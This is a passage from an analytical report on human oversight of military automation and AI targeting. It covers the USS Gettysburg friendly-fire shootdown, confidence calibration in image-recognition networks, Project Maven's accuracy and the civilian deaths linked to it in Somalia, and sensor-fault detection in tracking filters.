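The Army took some of this advice. It accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and put incidents like those of 2003 into the syllabus. Instructors began teaching trainees how to query the system to confirm or challenge a classification. But by 2017, courses were not much longer, and the Army still moved people to other posts before they became proficient.

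Hawley doubts that training can solve the whole problem. He calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". He would still keep automatic mode, because in a mass missile attack an operator who distrusted the computer and insisted on approving each step would be overwhelmed. He argues for choosing the mode to suit the threat and admitting that having a person at the console does not guarantee control.

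### USS Gettysburg

The US Navy released its investigation of the *Gettysburg* shootdown on 4 December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning crew members did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. The heavily redacted 152-page report itself gives equipment failures a larger role.

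*Gettysburg* was responsible for the air defence of the group around the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, but it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It also took no part in planning the strikes on Yemen that the carrier launched that evening. The Houthis, the Yemeni group under attack, responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Navy expected. The ships and aircraft spent several hours fending them off, according to Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*. Vane's description of bored Patriot crews therefore does not fit these operators.

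Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs what followed. Commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to air defence, and *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, was so surprised that he called his superiors. As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on the cruiser came to think that every friendly aircraft had landed. At 23:25 GMT on 21 December, already 22 December in the Red Sea, *Gettysburg* fired at an F/A-18 it had mistaken for an anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected. About a minute later the ship fired at another F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

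Several sources that could have identified the jets were impaired:

| Source | What it normally provides | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Coded replies from friendly aircraft | Intermittent faults, including out-of-date replies and missing replies in Mode 5, an encrypted mode |
| Link 16 data link | Friendly aircraft's reports of their own position and identity | Frequent losses, including about three hours that evening |
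| *Gettysburg*'s main radar | The ship's own tracks | Reduced coverage for a helicopter landing, until shortly before the ship fired |
| E-2D radar aircraft | A view from above the ships | Radar trouble |

Some of the crew knew that IFF was unreliable, but this information did not travel properly up the chain of command. Several told investigators that faults had been frequent during the deployment. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the combat information centre changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know IFF had malfunctioned. The F/A-18s appeared to them as unknown contacts. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

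That belief changed what an unknown contact meant. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 friendly aircraft approach the ship for every enemy missile, that missiles never reply to IFF, and that working equipment fails to get a reply from 2% of friends. The chance that a silent contact is a missile is then:

P(missile given no reply) = 1 ÷ (1 + 20 × 0.02) = 0.71

If the ship's IFF has failed completely, none of the friendly aircraft shows a reply, and the calculation becomes 1 ÷ (1 + 20), or about 0.05. The contact looks the same on the screen whether or not IFF is working, so a crew who wrongly believe that it is working will treat a 5% chance of a missile as a 71% chance. Real operators also consider speed, height and direction, and *Gettysburg*'s faults were intermittent, but the missing reply was much weaker evidence of a missile than the watch had reason to believe. They needed to learn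 the state of the equipment from the previous watch or from a display.

Navy investigators still criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They put most of the blame on Hodges, who decided to fire, and judged that decision wrong given the "totality of information" available. The Washington Times cites "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. Press accounts of the redacted report do not list them all, but one is fairly clearly that the aircraft were approaching a carrier conducting flight operations.

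Others besides Hodges could have stopped the firing. Someone called out over the radio circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer then overseeing the fight, did not order a cease-fire or cancel the engagement for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times. TWZ adds that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Even a prompt order could hardly have saved the first jet, and it would have had to come within about a minute to prevent the second launch. *Gettysburg*'s crew had a better chance to prevent the firing earlier, because they had hours, and in some respects weeks, to pass on word that IFF was failing. The Patriot crew had only one minute to question a symbol.

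The Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025. The theatre's fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, also accepted some responsibility, writing that he had not properly assessed the combined risk from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency. Navy officials later told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other surface ships. They said the service had spent more than $55 million to correct deficiencies in Aegis and had begun 15 training initiatives. The Defense Science Board had complained twenty years earlier that the military knew about a weakness in IFF and tolerated it, much as *Gettysburg*'s strike group later did.

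### Losses in 2026

Friendly fire has also destroyed US aircraft in the war with Iran, but investigators have yet to report whether faulty data, automation or human error was responsible. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss of three F-15Es in March to Kuwaiti air defences. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites press reports, unconfirmed by US officials, that a Kuwaiti fighter fired the missiles. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports the command's preliminary assessment that another US aircraft incorrectly targeted an F-16 lost on 4 December.

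## Image recognition that stays confident when the picture is poor

After the Tornado's loss, the British board of inquiry could examine Patriot's classification criteria because engineers had written them down. Image-recognition software usually has no written criteria. Engineers train a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures, and its criteria end up as millions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. The network also attaches a confidence score to each answer, and that score often stays too high when the picture is too poor to trust, which an operator might not expect.

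### From pixels to a confidence score

A digital image is a grid of numbers, each recording the light, heat or radar echo from one small part of the scene. Synthetic aperture radar builds its grid by sending out pulses as it moves and combining the echoes.

Target-recognition systems commonly use convolutional neural networks, according to Airwars. These networks slide small filters across the image. Each filter multiplies the pixels in a patch by a set of weights and adds up the results. The total is large where the patch contains a particular pattern, such as a bright edge on a dark background. The next layer applies filters to the output of the first. After many layers, some filters respond to arrangements of parts, such as a long tube on the back of a lorry. The network then draws boxes around likely objects and gives each box a raw score for every category it has learned.

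Suppose one box gets raw scores of 4 for launcher, 1 for lorry and 0 for bus. A formula called softmax turns these into percentages by raising e, about 2.72, to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

P(launcher) = e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.94

When a screen shows "launcher, 94%", the percentage comes from a formula that only makes the network's scores add up to one. The formula does not check how often the network has been right about similar detections. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) calls the result a normalised score that frequently exaggerates certainty.

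Training makes the exaggeration worse. The usual training method penalises a correct answer given with 70% confidence more than one given with 99%, so it keeps pushing scores up on pictures the network already gets right. It applies no such penalty to kinds of picture missing from the training set.

### Why a bad picture can still score 94%

Suppose the same vehicle appears in a worse image, and the raw scores fall to −1, −4 and −5. There is now less evidence for every category, but softmax still gives 94% because it depends only on the differences between scores, which haven't changed. If the worse image instead halves the original scores to 2, 0.5 and 0, the confidence falls to 74%. Confidence should fall when the image is worse, but someone would have to test the network on such images to find out whether 74% of the answers given with that confidence are correct.

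Haze weakens the evidence in a way that is easy to calculate. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, simulate smoke and dust with a standard optical formula:

recorded light = object's light × t + haze's own light × (1 − t)

Here t is the share of the object's light that gets through. In their heaviest smoke, t averages about 0.25, so two points on a lorry that differ by 40 units of brightness in clear air differ by only 10. Filters tuned to a 40-unit edge then respond weakly or respond to something else.

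Blur removes fine detail, so vehicles that differ only in detail start to look alike. A cluster of dead pixels adds sharp edges that are not in the scene, and the network's filters respond to them as they would to real edges. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) found that existing methods gave over-confident wrong answers because the networks relied on noisy patterns unrelated to the object.

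Snow and unfamiliar terrain change the background. If every launcher in the training pictures stood on dry ground, the network may have learned dry ground as part of what a launcher looks like. Camouflage gives the object the texture of its surroundings. Many detectors include a category for "nothing here", and they can give a well-hidden launcher a high score in that category.

Enemies can also produce these conditions deliberately. They have long used decoys and camouflage, but neural networks add another weakness, because small changes to an image can cut accuracy while the softmax score stays high.

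### Expected calibration error

To measure the gap between confidence and accuracy, researchers sort a network's answers into bins by confidence. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) sets out the method. For each bin, they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were correct. Expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, ignoring whether each is positive or negative, and weighted by how many answers fall in each bin:

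ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is an invented example with two bins and 100 detections in each kind of weather.

| | Clear air | Haze |
|---|---|---|
| High bin, average confidence 90% | 54 of 60 correct | 25 of 50 correct |
| Low bin, average confidence 60% | 22 of 40 correct | 20 of 50 correct |
| Expected calibration error | 0.02 | 0.30 |

In clear air, confidence matches accuracy in the high bin and is five points too high in the low bin, so the error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. In haze, confidence is 40 points too high in the high bin and 20 points too high in the low bin, so the error is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.30.

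A single error figure for a whole test set can hide this overconfidence. If only 5% of the detections come from hazy images, the combined error is about 0.03, which would give a buyer no reason to worry about haze. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* reports cloudy and cloud-free areas separately. It tested software that uses optical and radar images together to assign a category to every pixel. Under cloud, some of the strongest competing models were consistently over-confident, while the confidence of the paper's own model stayed close to its actual accuracy. This is direct evidence that confidence can stay too high when something blocks the view and that better design can reduce the problem, although labelling pixels is a different task from picking out a launcher.

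In tests of detectors, calibration error usually covers only the boxes that the network reports, which is a serious limitation for targeting. A missed launcher has no confidence score, so a detector could miss nearly everything and still have a calibration error close to zero.

### The Air Force model that was 90% confident

The best-known military example comes from a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer. Defense One reported it in December 2021 under the headline *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had performed well when the sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time, but Simpson said "it was confident that it was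 right 90 percent of the time."

Taken at face value, those two figures imply an expected calibration error of at least 0.65 for any choice of bins, more than twice the error in the invented haze.

In Simpson's example, the viewing angle and the number of missiles changed, but the pictures were not poor, and Simpson mentioned no bad weather or faulty sensor. A sharp image can be as unfamiliar to a network as a foggy one, so a warning based only on image quality would not have gone off. Simpson also gave no sample size and did not say whether the errors were false alarms, misses or wrong labels. The case is good evidence that a large confidence gap can happen, though it is weak evidence of how common such gaps are.

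Simpson blamed the training data. Developers could address this by collecting more, but photographs of Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle are much harder to get than photographs of pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic pictures, which software generates from real ones. This helps only if the synthetic pictures differ from the originals in the same ways that battlefield pictures do.

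### Project Maven in snow and jungle

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and the Maven Smart System later grew out of it. The accuracy figures most writers quote come from a February 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Military Times, the report cited Pentagon data in which human analysts correctly identified objects 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Other summaries of the report say the task was identifying a tank and the bad weather was snow.

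"Correct 60% of the time" could mean that Maven found 60% of the tanks, or that 60% of the things it labelled as tanks were tanks. In the invented launcher example, those two figures were 95% and 49%. The widely repeated figures also include no human score for snow. Analysts presumably do worse in snow too, and without their score nobody can tell whether the 24-point gap between analysts and Maven grows or shrinks. The figures also measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether Maven's confidence fell along with it.

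The people in that comparison were probably soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces Bloomberg's opening scene from a 2020 exercise. The software scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target, the soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

Newer evidence comes mainly from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. The Economist's review of it, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The change of background caused as big a drop as the one Bloomberg reported for bad weather. Early algorithms in Somalia labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan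 they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

Earlier reports were more favorable. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a claim of about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, writes that the detections were wrong more than half the time in the early Somalia deployment. The two claims concern different places and perhaps different measures, so both could be true. An accuracy figure for Maven means little without the place, season and type of target.

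In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explained that the models were not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. US staff gathered new satellite images and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight, partly on images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, after which the algorithms began to find things. Retraining like this can deal with a lasting change, such as a new country or a winter, but not with fog that arrives in the afternoon or a sensor that fails during a flight. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that sea spray on a lens sometimes stopped an algorithm on a small drone boat from tracking a ship.

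*Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre even after the retraining, when it had long been in use in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 500 square kilometres would give about 5,000 false detections. On its busiest day, the 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 targets to Ukraine. If it searched a similar area that day, its staff would have had to reject far more detections than they passed on.

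### Tests on deliberately damaged images

To study how software handles poor pictures, researchers take a test set with known answers, damage the images by a measured amount and run the same software again. Hendrycks and Dietterich established the practice with ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with noise, blur and simulated weather added at several strengths, and Michaelis and colleagues extended it to object detection. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues used such images and found that calibration generally worsened as the damage increased, even for networks whose confidence scores had been corrected on clean images.

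Those tests used ordinary photographs. In *WiSE-OD*, Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on thermal images, including LLVIP, a set of street-surveillance pictures of pedestrians. They applied 14 kinds of damage at the highest strength and measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. A detector's box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half.

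The table gives some of their results for a detector called Faster R-CNN. One version was trained only on ordinary colour photographs, and another had extra training on thermal images. The last column shows a third version, which the researchers made by averaging the internal weights of the other two.

| Damage to the thermal image | Colour training only | Extra thermal training | Averaged weights |
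|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 93.7 | 96.1 |
| Motion blur | 26.4 | 78.3 | 86.8 |
| Random black and white pixels | 56.6 | 71.3 | 88.5 |
| Fog | 59.6 | 50.9 | 84.5 |
| Snow | 33.7 | 13.5 | 66.0 |
| Low contrast | 47.5 | 0.0 | 10.6 |

Extra thermal training raised a detector's score on clean images by more than 20 points, but in simulated snow it did much worse than a detector with no thermal training. At low contrast it found nothing useful. An army that compared the two only on clean images would choose the one that performs worse in snow. Except at low contrast, averaging the two detectors' weights recovered most of the loss without further training or slower detection.

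The random pixels are the closest this test comes to dead pixels, although dead pixels stay in the same place from one image to the next. The snow is less realistic, because Medeiros and colleagues used effects that other researchers had designed for colour photographs, and real snow looks different in a thermal image. The fall from 93.7 to 13.5 is therefore not a forecast of how a thermal camera would perform in a blizzard. The comparison between detectors is more informative than the individual numbers.

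Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested three detectors on damaged aerial images. They took two sets of search-and-rescue images, one from high over wilderness and one from lower drone video, and applied nine kinds of damage at three strengths. They chose each detector's confidence threshold using clean images and kept it fixed, as a team in the field would have to.

Rain did little harm on the drone video, where no detector lost more than 11% of the people it had found in clean images. Low light did far more harm. At the darkest setting, which cut the light to 4.5%, equivalent to dim dusk, none of the three detectors found anyone in either set. On 300 real night photographs, they found two of 759 people. Training on milder darkness recovered between 6 and 19 percentage points in the simulated dusk, but the improvement did not carry over to the real night photographs.

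The test also casts doubt on simple measures of image quality. At the highest strength, simulated smoke and simulated dust reduced contrast almost equally, but one detector found 39% of people through the smoke and only 6% through the dust. A system that warned its operators whenever contrast fell below a set level would have treated the smoke and dust images alike.

These results only partly fit the usual account of over-confident AI, because the main failure was missing boxes. The few that remained were mostly still on the person. The confidence scores of the missing boxes had presumably fallen below the threshold, which in one sense was the correct response to the darkness, but the operator never saw those scores. An empty frame looks the same whether nobody is there or the image is too dark for the detector to work. In rescue work, this means people are left behind. In targeting, a civilian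 could walk into the area without being marked on the screen, and an operator who has learned to rely on the boxes could make an omission error by overlooking that person.

Maven's first users in Somalia saw its labels flicker. Manson told Hendrix that this happened because the software examined each video frame separately and might detect an object in one frame and not the next. The analysts found the flicker distracting and stopped using the software. Smoothing out the flicker makes the display calmer, but it also removes a crude sign that the software is close to its limit, since a vehicle doesn't vanish and return several times a second.

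Public tests on radar images lag behind. Radar works at night and through cloud, but *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists difficulties with radar images, including speckle, a grainy noise, and distortions that depend on the angle of view. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), a radar-recognition model tested on twelve benchmarks, held up under speckle-like noise. The paper acknowledges that it addresses calibration only indirectly and that its results do not establish how the model would cope with a different sensor, resolution or viewing geometry. A different viewing geometry caused the Air Force's model to fail in 2021.

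*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) notes that developers still build and test most ground-based drone detectors in clear air. *COD10K-C* (2026) is a new test of camouflage detection that applies eight kinds of damage to 2,026 images of hidden subjects. The subjects fall into aquatic, flying, land and amphibian groups, so a good score would be weak evidence that a system could detect a tank under netting.

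### Did Maven increase civilian deaths in Somalia?

Accuracy on test images matters because of its consequences for people. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars that The Intercept also published, compares US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

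| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum estimate of civilian deaths more than tripled. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 or so reflect more deaths per strike.

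Neither part is clear evidence that the software was responsible. Finding more targets faster was one of Maven's purposes, so its supporters would have predicted the higher tempo. But the rules for strikes had also changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that US forces could now attack anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group Al Shabab, whereas previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes. One would expect these changes to produce more strikes and more deaths per strike, with or without AI.

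The timing also weakens the comparison, because the looser rules came about nine months before Maven and the "before" period therefore includes some strikes under them. Monthly counts would be more useful than two-year totals, since they would show whether the counts jumped in the spring of 2017, which would be evidence against the software as the cause, or in 2018 with no further change in the rules, which would be evidence for it.

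Maven also can't have influenced strikes during at least part of the "after" period, because it was switched off. According to Kraus, special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. A contractor later persuaded them to try again, and over time they found it sometimes helped.

The death counts depend on how Airwars treats each report. Its older page, *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents with fair or confirmed evidence. US forces have confirmed five deaths. The study's minimum for just four years of the campaign is 104, which is above the older page's minimum of 91 for the whole campaign, so the two counts probably follow different rules. This uncertainty affects the totals more than whether deaths rose or fell, unless local reporting also improved after 2017.

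Shabibi is careful about most of this, naming the policy changes and accepting that the Pentagon's secrecy makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role across many cases. Shabibi claims more firmly that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to officials and companies who promise that AI will protect civilians, but the same missing records prevent anyone from showing that Maven increased harm. The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is literally true, but readers could easily take it to mean more than the data can support. The looser rules are probably the larger cause of the rise. Settling the question would require a list of strikes that recorded whether Maven was running and whether it or a person found the target first.

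### The vehicle at Barisha

Shabibi also describes one attack in which Maven's role is clearer. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, who were driving their friend Barakat, a farm labourer, home from work at an olive press. Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim.

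The detection comes from Manson's book and the victims' story from an interview with NPR, the US public radio network. If both concern the same vehicle, as Shabibi believes, then Maven's image recognition correctly identified a vehicle. The fatal mistake was about who was inside, which the label "vehicle" does not show even at 99% confidence, so better calibration would not have helped. Without the detection, however, the commander might never have known the vehicle was there to attack.

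The same ability can also protect people. *Point, click, destroy* describes another occasion, when US forces were about to launch a drone strike and an analyst saw a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him, but Maven detected him in under a second when the team later ran it on the same video. In both cases the software was good at detecting that something was there, and the outcome depended on what people took it to be. The Pentagon opened a second review of the Barisha attack after NPR investigated, but has never released the results, so the public still doesn't know why the commander judged the vehicle to be a threat.

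## Detecting bad data and withholding a recommendation

Software can check its own inputs before it recommends anything. One of the simplest checks comes from tracking filters, the programs that turn position readings into a track. This check catches most sudden faults but misses many gradual ones.

### How a tracking filter tests a reading

A tracking filter repeats two steps, described in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026). It first uses its last estimate to predict where the object is now. When a reading arrives, it then moves the estimate part of the way from the prediction towards the reading. How far it moves the estimate depends on how accurate each is assumed to be.

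In an invented example, a lorry is on a straight road, so its position is a single number. The prediction has a standard deviation (a typical error) of 12 m, and the sensor has one of 9 m. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent errors add. The gap between prediction and reading should therefore have a variance of 144 + 81 = 225, or a standard deviation of 15 m. The filter moves its estimate 144 ÷ 225, or 64%, of the way from the prediction towards the reading.

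Before it moves, it can test the reading:

score = gap² ÷ expected variance of the gap

A 60 m gap scores 3,600 ÷ 225 = 16. If the sensor is working and the filter's assumptions hold, only 5% of readings should score above 3.84, so the filter rejects this one. Here, any gap of more than about 29 m fails. The test can run during operations because it doesn't require knowing the lorry's true position.

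The 5% figure assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that engineers have specified the size of those errors correctly. It limits how many good readings the filter rejects, but not how many bad ones it accepts. The filter can also reject a correct reading if the lorry brakes hard, because its prediction is wrong.

The range of acceptable readings moves along with the prediction, unlike the window of the identification friend or foe (IFF) indicator on *Vincennes*.

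### Why a slow drift passes

Now suppose the lorry is parked and a sensor fault adds 5 m of error with each update. Without the sensor's ordinary noise, the first gap is 5 m and scores 25 ÷ 225, or about 0.11, so the filter accepts the reading and moves its estimate towards it. The next prediction starts from this slightly wrong position, which keeps the gap from growing beyond about 8 m, and the score levels off at 0.27. After 60 updates, every reading has passed, although the sensor is 300 m off and the filter's estimate is 297 m off.

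A filter that also estimates speed can do worse. It treats the drift as movement, and the gap shrinks towards zero.

One remedy is to combine the gaps from many updates, since a drift keeps pushing in the same direction, but this takes time. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) describes an earlier method of this kind that needed 15 seconds to detect a satellite-navigation position drifting at 5 m per second, by which time it was 75 m off.

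An independent sensor can expose the drift sooner. Suppose a second sensor also has a standard deviation of 9 m and doesn't share the fault. The difference between the two readings should have a variance of 81 + 81 = 162. After five updates the drift is 25 m and the score is 3.86, just over the threshold. After ten updates the score is 15.4. The comparison works because the second sensor hasn't followed the faulty one, as the filter's prediction has. The comparison doesn't show which sensor is wrong, so someone needs a third source or another reason to doubt one of them.

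If the second feed is a copy of the first, the difference between them stays at zero however many updates arrive. The standard formula for combining two independent readings gives a variance of (81 × 81) ÷ (81 + 81) = 40.5, so the stated error falls from 9 m to 6.4 m even though the position is as wrong as before. Gammelli and colleagues recommend a more cautious formula, covariance intersection, when designers don't know how their sources are related. For two identical 9 m estimates, it leaves the stated error at 9 m. This prevents false confidence but doesn't reveal the drift.

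Motion sensors are a real example of an independent check. They measure acceleration without using satellites, so their readings disagree with a false satellite signal. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which three phones' scores reliably exceeded their alarm thresholds under a strong false signal. The scores also rose where the real signal was weak or bounced off surroundings, so an alarm means that the two sources disagree, possibly because of poor reception.

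### Sensor health

Because 5% of good readings fail the test, one failure is weak evidence of a faulty sensor, so a health check keeps a history of results. In *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), a robot's data stream goes from "healthy" to "suspect" after a set number of consecutive failures, and to "fault" after a longer run. It recovers only after a run of good readings, which keeps the label from switching back and forth. If the filter becomes too uncertain, the system stops declaring new faults and marks the stream as temporarily uninformative.

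The history of rejections matters because a filter gets no new information when it rejects a reading. Its uncertainty grows, so it accepts a larger gap between the next reading and its prediction. In the lorry example, a sensor stuck 60 m from the predicted position would fail eight times in a row and pass on the ninth. A system that recorded the eight failures could have stopped using the sensor by then.

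According to *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (2022), a satellite receiver that loses its signal may keep reporting the last position it had. On a moving ship, the error grows with speed and time, and a second position estimate will reveal it. For a parked launcher, the frozen position stays correct until the launcher drives away, so a second estimate won't reveal the fault before then. Software can detect it by checking whether the time of measurement is advancing.

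When a sensor seems faulty, the filter can give its readings less weight instead of discarding them. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a vehicle in a storm whose camera readings keep failing while its radar works normally. The system raises the camera's stated error and relies more on the radar until the rain clears. In the lorry example, if the sensor's stated error were tripled from 9 m to 27 m, the filter would close only 16% of the gap between its prediction and each reading, down from 64%. If the fault is a steady offset, the filter can estimate the offset and subtract it.

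### When a sensor is missing or degraded

A neural network that combines sensors learns from its training data how much to rely on each one. It usually has no stated error for each sensor that engineers can raise to make the network rely on it less. The recent tests of such networks come from self-driving cars, which combine cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

*SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) tested three detectors with one sensor completely removed. The scores are mean average precision, from 0 to 100, on a public set of street scenes.

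| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar only | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion, a standard design | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| UniBEV, built to cope with a missing sensor | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| SB-BEVFusion, trained with sensors missing | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |

With both sensors working, the three perform similarly. Without lidar, the standard design finds almost nothing, even though the cameras still work. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 35.6 for camera-only detection on the same set of scenes. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different set-ups, but it suggests that the camera images contained plenty of information that the standard design could not use without lidar. If lidar failed, switching to a separate camera-only model would probably work much better than leaving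 the fused model running.

Training can give a detector some tolerance of sensor failure. *MambaFusion* (2026) randomly removed sensors during training, and its detector kept 85% of its average precision when the cameras failed and 67% when the lidar failed.

Partial damage is harder to notice than a missing sensor, because data keeps arriving in the right format. When Kumar and colleagues blurred parts of the camera images to imitate a dirty or fogged lens, the score for camera and lidar combined fell only from 68.5 to 65.7. When they deleted many of the lidar points, the combined score fell to 50.1 and the score for lidar alone fell to 34.1, so the cameras made up part of the loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five designs and found that the camera was the weak point, because the designs depended mainly on it. Adding a second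 sensor therefore doesn't fully protect a system from the failure of the one it relies on most.

*Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) adds a step to an existing detector to repair damaged data. The detector scored about 86 for finding cars in clean conditions. The repair raised its score from 35 to 55 in simulated snow and from 45 to 60 in simulated fog, with almost no change on clean data. The gain is useful, but both scores remain far below the clean score, and the repair step does not produce a calibrated warning that a sensor is degraded. An operator might see more detections without learning that the system was working from damaged data.

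A fallback mode is a reduced way of working that a system switches to when an input fails. It needs its own accuracy and confidence figures, measured with that input missing. If those figures are too poor for targeting, the system should keep showing the raw images but stop making recommendations.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Health checks look for faulty sensors, but the Air Force's over-confident program failed on data from a different sensor at a new viewing angle. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs are meant to catch this kind of failure by comparing each image with the training data.

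*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from US Navy and Air Force laboratories and a contractor, tests one such method on radar images. The researchers trained networks to recognise ten kinds of target from simulated images with heavy noise added. Just before a network assigns a label, it reduces each image to a list of 256 numbers. The method measures the distance from a new image's list to the closest list from a set of reference images like those used in training. The researchers flagged any image whose distance exceeded a limit, which they set so that about 1% of the reference images would exceed it.

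The table shows two of their 50 networks, which had the same design but different random starting weights.

| Test images | Network A: flagged | Network A: correct | Network D: flagged | Network D: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no added noise | 66% | 98% | 91% | 93% |
| Real, similar angle | 30% | 69% | 32% | 87% |
| Real, steeper angle | 88% | 26% | 96% | 81% |

The method flags images that are unlike the reference data, which is a poor guide to whether the network's answer is wrong. At the steeper angle, it flagged nearly every image for both networks, although network A was wrong about three-quarters of the time and network D about one-fifth. The steeper set had only 114 images of two kinds of target, but the method also flagged most of the simulated images, even though the networks labelled nearly all of them correctly.

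The method helped somewhat on the real images from a similar angle. Network D was right on 92% of the unflagged images and 78% of the flagged ones. Withholding every flagged answer would have cut its errors from 172 to 76, but would also have withheld 336 correct answers. The method also flagged every photograph of an everyday object and every image of random noise, so it can catch gross mistakes such as feeding the network the wrong kind of data.

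The 1% limit controls false warnings on familiar data, but it does not guarantee how many unfamiliar images the method will catch. Object detectors may also overlook an unknown object altogether, which leaves no box on the screen to flag. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) measures this problem.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a stronger guarantee by replacing a single label with a set of labels that should include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Beyond Confidence* (Kumar, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

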